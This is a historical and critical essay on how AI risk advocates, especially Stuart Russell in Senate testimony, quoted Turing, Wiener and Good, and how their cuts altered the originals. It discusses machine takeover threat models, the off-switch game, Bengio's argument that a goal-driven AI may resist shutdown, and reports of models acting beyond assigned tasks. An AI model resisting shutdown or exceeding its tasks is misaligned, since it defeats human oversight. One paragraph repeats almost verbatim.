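# Turing, Wiener and Good as authorities in AI risk advocacy, 2023–2025

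## The three authors and how their sentences reached the AI policy debate

Between 2023 and 2025, people who argued for action on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often quoted three scientists of the mid-twentieth century. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that anyone who starts a machine that acts too fast to be stopped had better be sure it has the right purpose. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine that far surpassed every person in intelligence could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Advocates used these sentences in Senate testimony, books, newspaper columns and campaign pages, mostly to show that worry about AI is old and that serious people have shared it. This is an appeal to authority, an argument that a claim deserves belief because a qualified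 person made it.

The modern debate uses terms that the three men did not have. A large language model, such as the one behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to be useful. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that matches or exceeds people in every relevant kind of task. Brundage (2015), reviewing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes superintelligence as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. Good called roughly the same thing an "ultraintelligent machine". Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built. Advocates cite the three men most often about this outcome.

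### Turing: a talk in Manchester, 1951

Turing (1912–1954) was an English mathematician. In 1936 he described, on paper, a machine that could carry out any computation, and during the Second World War he worked on German naval codes at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre. According to Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, he was Reader in Mathematics at the University of Manchester from 1948 to 1954. Computers were still new and rare in those years. Manchester and Cambridge had working ones, but Jones writes in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* that the National Physical Laboratory had not fully completed the ACE, a project Turing had already left.

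Newspapers widely publicized early computers as "electronic brains", but few people thought the machines could ever deserve the name. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, describes Turing as almost a lone voice on the side of the machines. His usual opponent, then, believed machine intelligence was impossible, and he wrote his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) in response to that view. The talk opens with the commonplace that "You cannot make a machine to think for you" and sets out to question it.

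Turing gave the talk to the '51 Society, a radio discussion programme that the BBC Home Service produced at its Manchester studio. In his introduction to *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, the historian of computing Jack Copeland explains that a guest spoke and a panel then discussed the talk. The regulars included the mathematicians Max Newman and Peter Hilton and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, so Turing was speaking partly to colleagues and partly to a general radio audience. The exact date is uncertain. The archive entry for *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951) lists two typescripts of a lecture and dates them only "c. 1951".

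Most of the talk is about teaching a machine. Turing imagines one with a typewriter keyboard, a memory of everything it has typed and read, and two keys that stand for pleasure and pain. A schoolmaster who knows nothing about how it works inside educates it, partly through games such as chess and Go. Turing discusses the consequences only in the last paragraph, where he supposes "for the sake of argument" that such machines are possible. He thinks they would soon outstrip human powers, and he expects they would take control, as in Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*. The text was hard to find for decades, and the journal *Philosophia Mathematica* reprinted it in 1996 in a feature for documents "otherwise not readily available".

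Turing gave a second radio talk in 1951, "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the BBC first aired on 15 May. It also includes a passage about machines that might outthink people. Gonçalves prints the two passages one after the other. They differ in tone and hedging, so it matters which one a writer quotes.

### Wiener: a lecture in Chicago, 1959

Wiener (1894–1964) was a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, traces Wiener's interest in machines to wartime work on an antiaircraft cannon, from which he and his colleagues developed the science of information feedback systems. Wiener named it cybernetics, and soon after the war he began to write and lecture about its social and ethical consequences. Of the three men, only he regularly addressed the dangers of machines in public.

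*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) adapts a lecture that Wiener gave on 27 December 1959 at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association's Committee on Science in the Promotion of Human Welfare hosted the lecture. The association's journal, *Science*, published the four-page article on 6 May 1960, so it reached scientists across disciplines.

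Wiener was writing about machines that played board games. The learning programs of the day played what he called a fair amateur game of chess, and at checkers they could beat the person who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play. Wiener wrote that such machines had escaped "the completely effective control of the man who has made them". Some of his friends in the field expected machines to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years. Wiener declined to make a forecast because he was not a chess expert.

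Wiener moved from checkers to cases where losing does more harm. A factory owner who sets a bottle plant to maximum output may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games may win on points even as the country is lost. In both cases Wiener worries that the machine's goal differs from what its owner wants, which AI researchers now call a misspecified objective, and that the machine acts too fast for anyone to step in. His famous sentence about purpose includes both problems, but people who quote it have sometimes left one out.

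### Good: a technical chapter, 1965

Irving John Good (1916–2009) was a British statistician who worked with Turing at Bletchley Park and afterwards at Manchester. The film-maker James Barrat interviewed Good's friends for his book *Our Final Invention*. In an extract from the book, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat writes that Good and Turing discussed intelligent machines and an automatic chess player during the war. In 1960 IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network (a program loosely modelled on connected brain cells) that learned to recognise simple visual patterns. Afterwards he thought such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine.

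*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is a chapter in a volume of the series *Advances in Computers*. Good based it on talks to two specialist audiences, a conference on biocommunications at the University of California, Los Angeles, in October 1962 and a meeting of electrical engineers in January 1963. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. The chapter runs to more than fifty pages, most of them about how a brain, or an artificial net like one, might store memories and meanings. The widely quoted passage is in a short early section on what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. Good wrote that any project needs its largest share of speculation at the start, and he did not apologize for his own.

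Good's chapter opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so it was not a plea for caution. The passage on the intelligence explosion concludes that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is docile enough to explain how to control it. Good later became more pessimistic. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among papers that Good's assistant had kept, he suspected that "survival" in his opening line should read "extinction".

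None of the three claimed to have originated the idea that machines might take over from mankind. Turing and Wiener both credited the novelist Samuel Butler, and Good remarked that his point was seldom made outside science fiction. Later readers who wanted respectable sources for the idea would find its link to fiction awkward.

### How the sentences travelled before 2023

Writers on AI were quoting Good's passage long before 2023. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted it in his 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity*, including the proviso and Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive "within the twentieth century". In academic philosophy, Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credited Good with the basic argument and began his own analysis from the same passage. Campaigning organisations also took it up. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues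 opened the abstract of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* with Good and 1965. They worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that began working on the dangers of superintelligence long before the subject became popular.

Turing's sentence reached the same circle through a timeline of early ideas about AI as a potential catastrophe. Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI under its earlier name, posted the timeline on 31 March 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of the institute's supporters wrote. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which he published under his username, lukeprog (2012), runs from Butler in 1863 to Vinge in 1993. The entry for 1951 quotes Turing with cuts marked by dots. It keeps "it seems probable" but omits the supposition "for the sake of argument", which comes earlier in Turing's paragraph, and it stops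 just before the mention of *Erewhon*. Good has entries for 1959, 1970 and 1982, with the 1965 chapter as a cross-reference, but Wiener does not appear.

Muehlhauser compiled the list partly to weaken appeals to authority. He wrote that such ideas do not appear all at once "in the minds of a Few Great Men". When the programmer Wei Dai doubted in the comments that the post had been worth the time, Muehlhauser answered that history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and give a truer picture of how many people had been involved. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, said the list could also signal to casual readers that publications on the subject went back many decades.

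There was already demand for that second use. The clearest statement I know of why the old names were cited is a comment under an earlier post in the series, *AI Risk and Opportunity*. The commenter asked for the words "professor of computer science" beside Vinge's name, because readers were dismissing AI risk as "straight out of science fiction" and the title would help.

A commenter on an earlier post in the series, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, had already asked for a credential, the words "professor of computer science", beside Vinge's name. The commenter did not dispute the argument, but thought the title would probably help because readers were apparently dismissing AI risk as "straight out of science fiction". LessWrong later condensed Muehlhauser's series into a reference article, *History of AI risk thought*, which gave the lineage a permanent page.

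Wiener reached LessWrong in 2013, a year after the timeline, when a contributor posted extracts from the *Science* article and remarked on how strongly they overlapped with the site's own discussions of AI risk. The extracts were long and included the opening condition of the sentence about purpose. A companion post, *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, explains that the contributor was reading Wiener for a MIRI project on the question "Can we know what to do about AI?" Wiener was a test of how well somebody had predicted the effects of a technology and acted on the prediction. The post also covers his fear that automation would cause mass unemployment. The contributor thus treated Wiener as a forecaster whose record could be checked, which is more demanding than quoting him as an authority.

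Two books then brought the sentences to general readers. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced Good as the chief statistician of Turing's code-breaking team, a description that lends him some of Turing's fame, and quoted the 1965 passage with its proviso. Bostrom already called the passage "oft-quoted". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, brought all three men together in *Human Compatible* (2019). He used Turing on the prospect of losing control, Wiener on the danger of giving a machine the wrong objective, and Good on the intelligence explosion. After 2019, anyone who wanted a historical quotation about AI risk could find one in Russell's book without consulting the original publications.

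Academic histories were more guarded in assessing the early texts. In a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, Burden and several co-authors (2023) call most thinking about human-level AI before the turn of the millennium "extremely speculative". Their example is Turing, who admitted in his best-known paper, published in 1950, that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

### Why 2023 created a demand

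OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within months legislators who were new to AI risk were asking whether they needed to think about it. On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On 25 July it heard from Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, along with Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. Witnesses at such hearings have only a few minutes to speak, so it is far easier for them to quote a sentence by Turing than to explain an argument about machine objectives.

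On 30 May, between the two hearings, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement gave no reasons and drew its force from its signatories, who included Bengio, his fellow researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics could readily reply that the danger was science fiction, or that companies were advertising the power of their own products. Quoting a dead scientist helps against the second reply because he has no shares in an AI company. It helps against the first only if the audience does not ask where he got the idea, since Turing's own sentence ends with a reference to a novel.

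### Three questions for a quotation

Most cuts made in quoting an author do no harm. The harmful ones are easier to find by checking which words the quoter cut, which hedge or condition went with them, and what the quoter used the remaining words to support. A hedge is a word or clause that limits a claim, such as Turing's "it seems probable". A condition is the "if" part of a claim, and the author asserts the rest only if the condition is met.

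An example from before the rush shows why all three questions are needed. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture at Gresham College, London, in May 2019, Wilks (2019) quoted Turing's other radio talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", and called it a "warning". In the passage as Gonçalves prints it, Turing first compares the danger from thinking machines with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us. He then says that the new danger is much closer, that "if it comes at all" it will almost certainly come within the next millennium, and that it is "remote but not astronomically remote". Wilks went straight from the humbling of our species to the anxiety the danger can give us, without marking the cut. He left out the pigs and rats, the "if", the thousand years and the word "remote". Wilks was using the passage to show that the idea of artificial superintelligence goes back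 at least to 1951, and the shortened version is adequate for that purpose, but someone using it to argue that the danger is close would need to restore the missing lines.

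## Turing's sentence in Stuart Russell's Senate testimony of July 2023

At the Senate subcommittee hearing of 25 July 2023, Stuart Russell used Turing's sentence twice, in his long written statement and in the short one he delivered aloud, and he worded it differently each time. He was addressing senators who were deciding whether to regulate an industry, so leaving out a hedge could do more damage than in the public lecture where Wilks quoted Turing to show that an idea was old.

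### Turing's paragraph and the two Senate versions

The sentence comes from the last paragraph of "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". Turing asks his listeners to assume "for the sake of argument" that intelligent machines are "a genuine possibility", and to consider the consequences of building them. He predicts great opposition unless religious tolerance has grown greatly since Galileo's day, including opposition from intellectuals "afraid of being put out of a job". He thinks the intellectuals would probably be wrong about their jobs. They would have plenty to do in trying to understand the machines and keep up with them, "for it seems probable that once the machine thinking method had started" it would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could talk to one another "to sharpen their wits". Turing concludes that people would have to expect the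 machines to take control "at some stage", as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell quoted two parts of this paragraph, joined by an ellipsis. His footnote gives the title, the year and the archive that holds the typescript, so a Senate aide could have checked the quotation. The official hearing record, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), is the best source for the spoken version. In it, Russell tells the subcommittee that Turing "warned in 1951 that once AI outstrips our feeble powers", people would have to expect the machines to take control.

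| Part of the passage | Turing's talk | Russell's written testimony | Russell's spoken statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening assumption | "for the sake of argument" | left out | left out |
| Hedge | "it seems probable" | kept | left out |
| What outstrips people | "the machine thinking method" | kept | "AI" |
| How soon | "it would not take long" | kept | left out |
| Reasons | the machines do not die, and they sharpen their wits by conversing | replaced by dots | left out |
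| When control passes | "At some stage therefore" | kept | left out |
| Conclusion | "we should have to expect the machines to take control" | kept | kept |
| Ending | the reference to Butler's *Erewhon* | left out | left out |

Russell's written testimony keeps every hedge in the sentences it quotes but omits the assumption that opens Turing's paragraph. Because of that assumption, Turing wrote the whole passage in the conditional. In the British English of 1951, "we should have to expect" means "we would have to expect", if such machines were possible. A reader who sees the line alone can easily take "should" as advice. The introduction to Russell's *What will happen if we succeed with artificial intelligence?* (2024), a speech from the Kavli Prize banquet in Oslo, drops the conditional and states that Turing "concluded" that "We should expect that machines will take control".

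Russell partly restored the assumption by placing the quotation under a heading about the potential risks of general-purpose AI, one page after asking "what if we succeed" in creating it. Anyone reading the document in order knows that the subject is a machine nobody has built.

Russell changed Turing's sentence more when he spoke. Dropping "it seems probable" matters less than it might appear, because Turing applied that hedge to the claim that machines would soon outstrip people. Russell made the outstripping a condition, which needs no hedge, though "once" suggests, as "if" would not, that the condition will be met. Dropping "At some stage" matters more. Turing described a sequence in which the method starts, the machines surpass people, and the machines take control. He called the first interval short and did not say how long the second would be. The spoken version has no second interval,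 so a listener could reasonably think that machines take control as soon as they become cleverer.

The word "AI" is an anachronism, as Russell knew, since he traces the term in his written testimony to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Updating an obscure phrase for a live audience is normal practice, and few senators would have known what a "machine thinking method" was. But "AI" covers far more than the old phrase did. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, had opened an earlier hearing with an introduction written by ChatGPT and read in an imitation of his voice, so for the people in the room "AI" included products already on sale.

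The senators also could not hear where Turing's words began and ended. Russell's *AI Regulation*, the transcript of his opening statement published by his research centre at Berkeley, has quotation marks around the borrowed phrases and ellipses between them, but the official record has neither. Russell gave the correct date and source, which some earlier reports did not. A writer for *Prospect*, covering a 2021 lecture by Russell, attributed the 1951 words to Turing's 1950 paper, omitted the hedge, and inserted a sentence from the other radio talk between them.

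### What the cuts removed

The ellipsis in the written testimony replaces a single sentence, which contains the only reasons Turing gives between his claims that machines would surpass people and that they would take control. He writes that there would be "no question of the machines dying" and that they could improve one another by talking. The word "therefore" comes almost immediately afterwards, so his conclusion rests partly on these two points.

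Turing does not spell out how they do so, but the rest of the talk suggests an explanation. When a person dies, the next person has to start learning again from nearly nothing, whereas Turing's learning machine would keep its memory and go on adding to it. Machines that could teach one another would also no longer need the human schoolmaster. A lead that keeps growing without depending on people is a better reason to expect machines to take control than a lead at one moment.

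Without the omitted sentence, Turing's "therefore" implies that machines will take control because they will be cleverer than people. A sceptic can answer that cleverness and power are different things, since professors do not usually govern their countries. Turing's full version is open to the same reply, because he never explains how the machines would get money, offices or weapons, but a senator who read it would at least have two claims about machines to examine.

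Russell gave his own reasons, chiefly the misspecified objective, which he calls the King Midas problem after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. His example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Developers trained it to maximize clicks, and he argues that it learned to manipulate its users. A more intelligent system could also block human interference, acquire resources and deceive people to achieve its objective. Russell also argued that AI systems would not need bodies or built-in weapons to do harm, because in 2023 they could already send email, buy goods and services (including DNA synthesis) and hire people to carry out tasks.

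In *If We Succeed*, published a year before the hearing, Russell (2022) had already argued that the usual way of building AI would become less and less tenable because people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly. Turing's paragraph does not discuss objectives. The quotation therefore introduces an argument that Turing did not make, and Russell's case would be just as strong without the quotation.

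Russell left out the words just before the quotation. He printed "It seems probable" with a capital letter, as the start of a sentence. In Turing's text, those words begin the last part of a sentence about jobs, and that part explains why intellectuals would be kept busy. Turing thought the intellectuals' fear of unemployment was probably mistaken. Russell disagreed, writing in the same testimony that recent research accepts long-term technological unemployment as inevitable, and he listed lawyers, writers and artists among those whom the new tools threatened. Russell could reasonably accept Turing's view on control without accepting his view on jobs. But a senator who believed Turing about control because he was, as Russell put it, "the founder of computer science" would have had the same reason to believe him about jobs, and could not have noticed the disagreement from the part that Russell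 quoted.

At the other end Russell stopped before *Erewhon*, putting a full stop where Turing had a comma. A Victorian novel would have been awkward in that room. Blumenthal had opened the hearing by saying that what rivets people's attention is "the science fiction image" of a device out of control, and he went on to insist that the future is "not science fiction or fantasy". Russell had a footnote complaining that films such as *Terminator* lead people to worry about conscious machines, when the real problem is competent ones. The reference to Butler is still informative, because it shows that Turing was pointing to an idea his listeners could find in a novel and was not reporting a result. (Historians dispute how seriously he meant it.)

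### "Answered", "ignored" and the email from the aliens

Russell's framing of the quotation changed its meaning more than his cuts did. In the written testimony he first asked how people can maintain power, forever, over entities "that will eventually become more powerful than us". He then wrote that Turing "answered this question in 1951". Nobody had asked Turing that question, since his opponents doubted that a machine could think at all. The question also assumes that such machines will exist, which Turing had assumed only for the sake of argument. An answer would give a method of keeping power or a reason why every method must fail. Turing said what he expected to happen and did not discuss any attempt to prevent it.

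Russell then wrote, "We have largely ignored this warning", which became "pretty much completely ignored" in the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee record of the spoken version. The written wording is defensible as a statement about effort, since Russell noted elsewhere in his testimony that foundations and private individuals paid for most research on AI safety, and that the National Science Foundation had only recently set up a small programme. But it is an odd thing to say about Turing's text, because hardly anyone apart from the original radio audience had access to the talk before a journal reprinted it in 1996. By then, Wiener and Good had both written about machines that might escape human control. A writer in Air Mail made a similar complaint on Russell's behalf, saying that "no one much listened" to what he had been saying since the 1990s.

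Russell then compared humanity's response to sending an automatic out-of-office reply to an alien civilization that had "warned us by email that it would arrive in 50 years". In his spoken testimony, he said "its impending arrival" instead of mentioning the 50 years.

Turing gave no date in this talk, and in the other one he spoke of a millennium. Fifty years from 1951 would have ended in 2001. The fifty-year figure looks much more like the modern forecasts that Russell quoted elsewhere in his testimony. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, had believed that human-level AI was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" before he cut his estimate to between 5 and 20. The comparison with aliens also presents the event as certain, because aliens who announce a visit know their own plans. Turing was reasoning about machines that did not exist and that he had assumed to be possible.

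A third difference is that people build AI systems but would have no control over whether aliens arrive. The alien comparison therefore works against Russell's own purpose, because it suggests that people can only prepare. He was asking Congress to make developers show that their systems meet safety criteria before selling them, which is a way of deciding what gets built.

Russell's "It's as if" introduces a joking comparison, mainly about the complacency of the out-of-office reply, and it would be unfair to read too much into it. Right after the opening statements, however, Blumenthal said that the email was "a siren blaring for everyone to hear and see: AI is here", and that the danger was not only at "some distant point in the future". He did not mention Turing, and his first question was about threats to the 2024 election. Within minutes, the comparison had helped turn an expectation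 about hypothetical machines into a remark about the present. Other witnesses also contributed to this change. Dario Amodei had spoken of serious biological risks within two to three years, and Yoshua Bengio of human-level AI in perhaps five.

Blumenthal also repeated a story from Russell's written testimony. In September 1933 Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". According to Russell, Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story sits oddly with the Turing quotation, because if Rutherford could be so wrong about his own subject, Turing's eminence is little guarantee that he was right. Russell used the story to argue that it is better to prepare too early than too late. That reason for caution holds whether or not Turing was a good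 forecaster, and it supports Russell's case better than the quotation does.

### A claim about machines that did not yet exist

Less than a minute before he came to Turing, Russell told the subcommittee that large language models "do not constitute AGI, but they are a piece of the puzzle", so he was not using Turing to suggest that ChatGPT was about to take over. He gave his reasons in writing. The models of July 2023 had no memory beyond the text they were processing, and they could not deliberate at length before answering because each input passed through a fixed number of layers. They also still got multi-digit addition wrong after seeing millions of examples.

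Russell wrote that more data and computing power were unlikely to lead to AGI by themselves. His example was LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves from over a billion light years away. People built it using centuries of physics, and he thought nobody had any idea how a language model could do something similar. He expected AGI to require several more conceptual breakthroughs: a consistent internal model of the world, a way of learning that accumulates discoveries, and the ability to plan over long periods. A year later, in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he still thought language models might be "a detour on the route to AGI".

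Russell used the quotation faithfully on the most important point. Turing was writing about a machine that could think for itself, which did not yet exist, and Russell applied his words to the same kind of machine, which he also said nobody had. Wilks's trimmed version in 2019 had made a remote danger look closer. In his testimony, Russell instead bases the sense that the danger is near on the forecasts of living researchers, whom he names, and on the 50 years in the email.

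Russell also saw dangers in existing models. He argued that because developers train them to imitate people, they may absorb human goals such as persuading someone or becoming rich, and that nobody could find out which goals a given model had. He did not cite Turing to support this concern about controlling present systems. Most of his requests to the subcommittee also had other grounds. He wanted a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, and the recall of systems that break the rules. Only his request for a kill switch, to be used when a system copies itself or breaks into other computers, comes close to what Turing was describing.

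Russell's list of weaknesses has dated faster than the rest of his testimony, and the argument about control now concerns systems that exist. In his 2023 opening statement, Amodei singled out the danger of the misuse of biology. In September 2026 he warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, as Veiga (2026) reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed by then that some of their models had acted on their own, beyond their assigned tasks. Events can show Amodei's warning to be wrong because it describes a mechanism and gives a time frame, unlike Turing's prediction, which gives no date beyond "at some stage".

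### The same words with a stronger introduction

On 6 December 2023 Russell took part in a Senate forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) reused the Turing quotation exactly as it appeared in July, including the hedge, the dots and the footnote. He left out the passage about aliens, including its reference to 50 years. He also changed his introduction to the quotation from saying that Turing had "answered" the question of control to saying that Turing "viewed the problem as insoluble".

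Turing's paragraph does not support the word "insoluble". Turing said what he expected to happen, but he did not say that nobody could prevent it, and in his other radio talk of 1951 he mentioned keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The best defence of "insoluble" is that Turing named no remedy in the passage quoted, and might have been expected to name one if he saw one. That is an inference from silence, in the last few lines of a talk about something else. Because Russell presented it as Turing's view, a senator could not tell it apart from the quotation underneath.

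Russell had been milder in an earlier chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he introduced the same two sentences by writing that we "may lose control altogether, as noted by Turing". He went further after the testimony. The Institute for Ethics in AI (2025) announced a talk at Oxford in which he would argue that Turing had "predicted the eventual loss of human control" and was right to be concerned but "wrong to think that doom is inevitable". An undated lecture abstract on a University of Pittsburgh page gives the same verdict and describes Turing as predicting that the arrival of "AGI" would put machines in control.

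These abstracts help to explain the word "insoluble". Russell believes that the problem has a solution. He proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it, an approach he calls assistance games, and he told the Senate in July that developers would eventually produce AI that is "provably safe and beneficial". In his account, Turing sees the danger and despairs, and later researchers find the way out. Russell was therefore not asking anyone to accept Turing's whole opinion, and his appeal to authority is fairly mild because he goes on to contradict Turing. But it makes Turing seem more pessimistic than he was on paper. The word "doom" is Russell's, and Turing's paragraph has people still at work after the machines have overtaken them, trying to understand what the machines tell them. Turing does not describe the machines' eventual control as the end of anybody.

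### Bengio and Bourgon without the warning

Bengio testified beside Russell and was at least as worried. He did not mention Turing in his opening statement. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) cited Turing once, for the test he proposed in 1950, in which a person exchanging text has to work out whether the other party is a human or a machine. Bengio treated the test as "a milestone of future AI capability" and wrote that progress had now reached it. He added that ChatGPT "can feel human to many of us" and had mastered language at least on the surface, but was not human-level AI. He drew the same comparison in a post on his site, *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate*.

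Here Turing provides a standard for measuring AI progress. Readers who doubt that ChatGPT has reached the milestone can talk to it and judge for themselves, whether or not they trust Turing's predictions. The milestone supports Bengio's argument that AI had advanced faster than he and his colleagues expected, which is why he had shortened his forecast for human-level AI from between a few decades and a century to between a few years and a couple of decades. Reaching the milestone does not show whether such machines would take control.

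Bengio argued that a system given a goal may work out that it cannot reach the goal if somebody turns it off, and may then resist. He compared this to the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and added that it "may sound like science fiction" but was "sound and real computer science". Russell had cut Turing's reference to fiction, whereas Bengio kept his own and answered the objection it invites.

Bengio also came close to the sentence that Russell had replaced with an ellipsis, in which Turing said that machines would not die and could converse to sharpen their wits. Bengio wrote that machines built on the principles of human intelligence would probably surpass it, because AI systems "can last virtually indefinitely", while human brains age and die, and because they can learn very fast by taking in data across many connected computers. Pooling data is not the same as conversing, but the two ideas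 serve much the same purpose. Bengio credited these points to a recent conference talk by Hinton. The subcommittee thus received Turing's conclusion from Russell, who omitted the reasons for it, and very similar reasons from Bengio, who did not attribute them to Turing.

Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, attended the same December forum as Russell. His five-page submission, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023), begins its history of AI in 1956 and does not draw on Turing, Wiener or Good, although the abstract of an earlier MIRI paper opened with Good's 1965 argument. Bourgon's conclusion was harsher than Russell's or Bengio's. He argued that if developers build smarter-than-human AI before anyone has solved the problem of aligning it with human interests, the most likely outcome is human extinction. He also wrote that the systems of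 the day "do not pose an existential threat".

Bourgon's statement still appeals to authority. He quotes Hinton twice, once on the poor record of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones and once on how little researchers understand the networks they train. But Hinton helped invent those networks, and a senator could have invited him to explain his views. Bourgon used a pattern to support the claim that machines would not stop at the human level. When scientists automate a mental task such as chess, he wrote, machines generally surpass the best people quickly and permanently, and he expected the same of scientific research, persuasion and planning how to gain power. Turing had stated in 1951, without an example, that it "would not take long" for machines to surpass people. Bourgon's evidence is open to the objection that gaining power, unlike chess, has no fixed rules or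 clear winner, and a legislator can weigh that objection without knowing who Turing was.

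## Whether Turing's remark was a warning

Russell told the Senate subcommittee that Turing had "warned" people about machines taking control. Some of Turing's closest readers would describe the remark differently. Proudfoot, in *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), an essay for IEEE Spectrum, argues that Turing "poked fun at the fear of out-of-control AI". Bernardo Gonçalves, in his 2023 article *Irony with a Point*, thinks Turing was being ironic but had a serious point. On his reading, Turing was needling intellectuals who thought they were irreplaceable, and he looked forward to the machines.

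Advocates usually take Turing literally. Information Age's *Alan Turing’s nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* reports Sir John Dermot Turing's view that nobody could contain a superhuman machine by pulling the plug, because it would already have spread across the internet. The article then quotes Alan Turing's sentence about machines taking control, but leaves out the supposition that introduces it and the reference to a novel that ends it.

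People often confuse two of Turing's talks, and separating them helps in judging between these readings. The line about control comes from the end of the Manchester talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", and the line about a danger that can give us anxiety comes from the BBC talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", although BBC radio carried both. Journalists, including at Prospect, have mixed them up, and so have specialists. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) attributes to the BBC talk a passage on the "education" of machines that comes from the Manchester one. Proudfoot uses the words "And then, he said" to join the BBC talk's time limit of a millennium to the Manchester line about control, though Turing never attached that time limit to that prediction.

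### What Turing said in the BBC talk

Turing spent most of the BBC talk defending the description of computers as brains. Near the end he turned from the rational arguments to "the irrational arguments". Many people opposed the idea of a thinking machine, he said, "simply because they do not like the idea", and he could see why they found it unpleasant. A machine that could think might think more intelligently than people, "and then where should we be?" People would feel humbled as a species even if they kept the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments.

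Turing then turned to pigs and rats, in a part of the passage that Wilks later cut. People have lived with these animals for so long, without their getting much cleverer, that nobody worries about being superseded by them. Turing thought the danger from machines was "much closer". He hedged this by saying "if" it came, allowing up to a millennium for it, and calling it "remote but not astronomically remote", but he still said that it could give us anxiety.

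The word "irrational" gives some support to the view that Turing was mocking the fear. He could also have been voicing the thoughts of the people he was describing when he asked "where should we be?" Martin Armstrong, who reviewed the talk for the BBC weekly The Listener, heard it that way. Jones quotes him attributing the question to people who dislike the idea of a thinking machine. No recording survives, so nobody can check whether Turing sounded amused.

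But Turing called the fear irrational only as an argument about whether machines could think, since disliking a conclusion is no reason to think it false. He did not say that the fear itself was groundless, as would have been natural if he were making fun of it. He remarked that speakers on the subject usually offer "a grain of comfort", some human trait that no machine could ever imitate. He said "I cannot offer any such comfort", because he believed that nobody could set limits on what machines could imitate.

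Turing gave "within the next millennium" as an outer limit, not as the date he expected. Earlier in the same talk, he thought it probable that by the end of the century, about fifty years away, a machine could answer typed questions so well that people would find it extremely difficult to tell it from a man. He offered no best guess for when machines might supersede people, but he called that danger remote, so the talk does not support advocates who argue for a short timeline.

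### How both sides have cut the passage

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, uses the BBC talk to introduce a mathematical model of a robot that can disable its own off switch. In the model, the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone if it is uncertain what the person wants and the person chooses rationally. The paper says that Turing "felt it necessary to point out" the challenge of controlling a machine of superhuman intelligence, and it calls switching the machine off Turing's "idea". In the talk, Turing mentioned switching off in an "even if" clause, to say that people would be humbled whether or not they kept control.

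Their quotation replaces the pigs and rats with an ellipsis. It then makes a second, unmarked cut between "this new danger" and "is certainly something which can give us anxiety", removing the mention of the millennium and the word "remote". The version Wilks read out in 2019 has the same unmarked cut. Two people would be unlikely to make it independently, so Wilks probably copied a passage that somebody else had already shortened. He had no interest in making the danger look close, since most of his lecture argues that Bostrom's account of superintelligence is closer to science fiction than to AI research.

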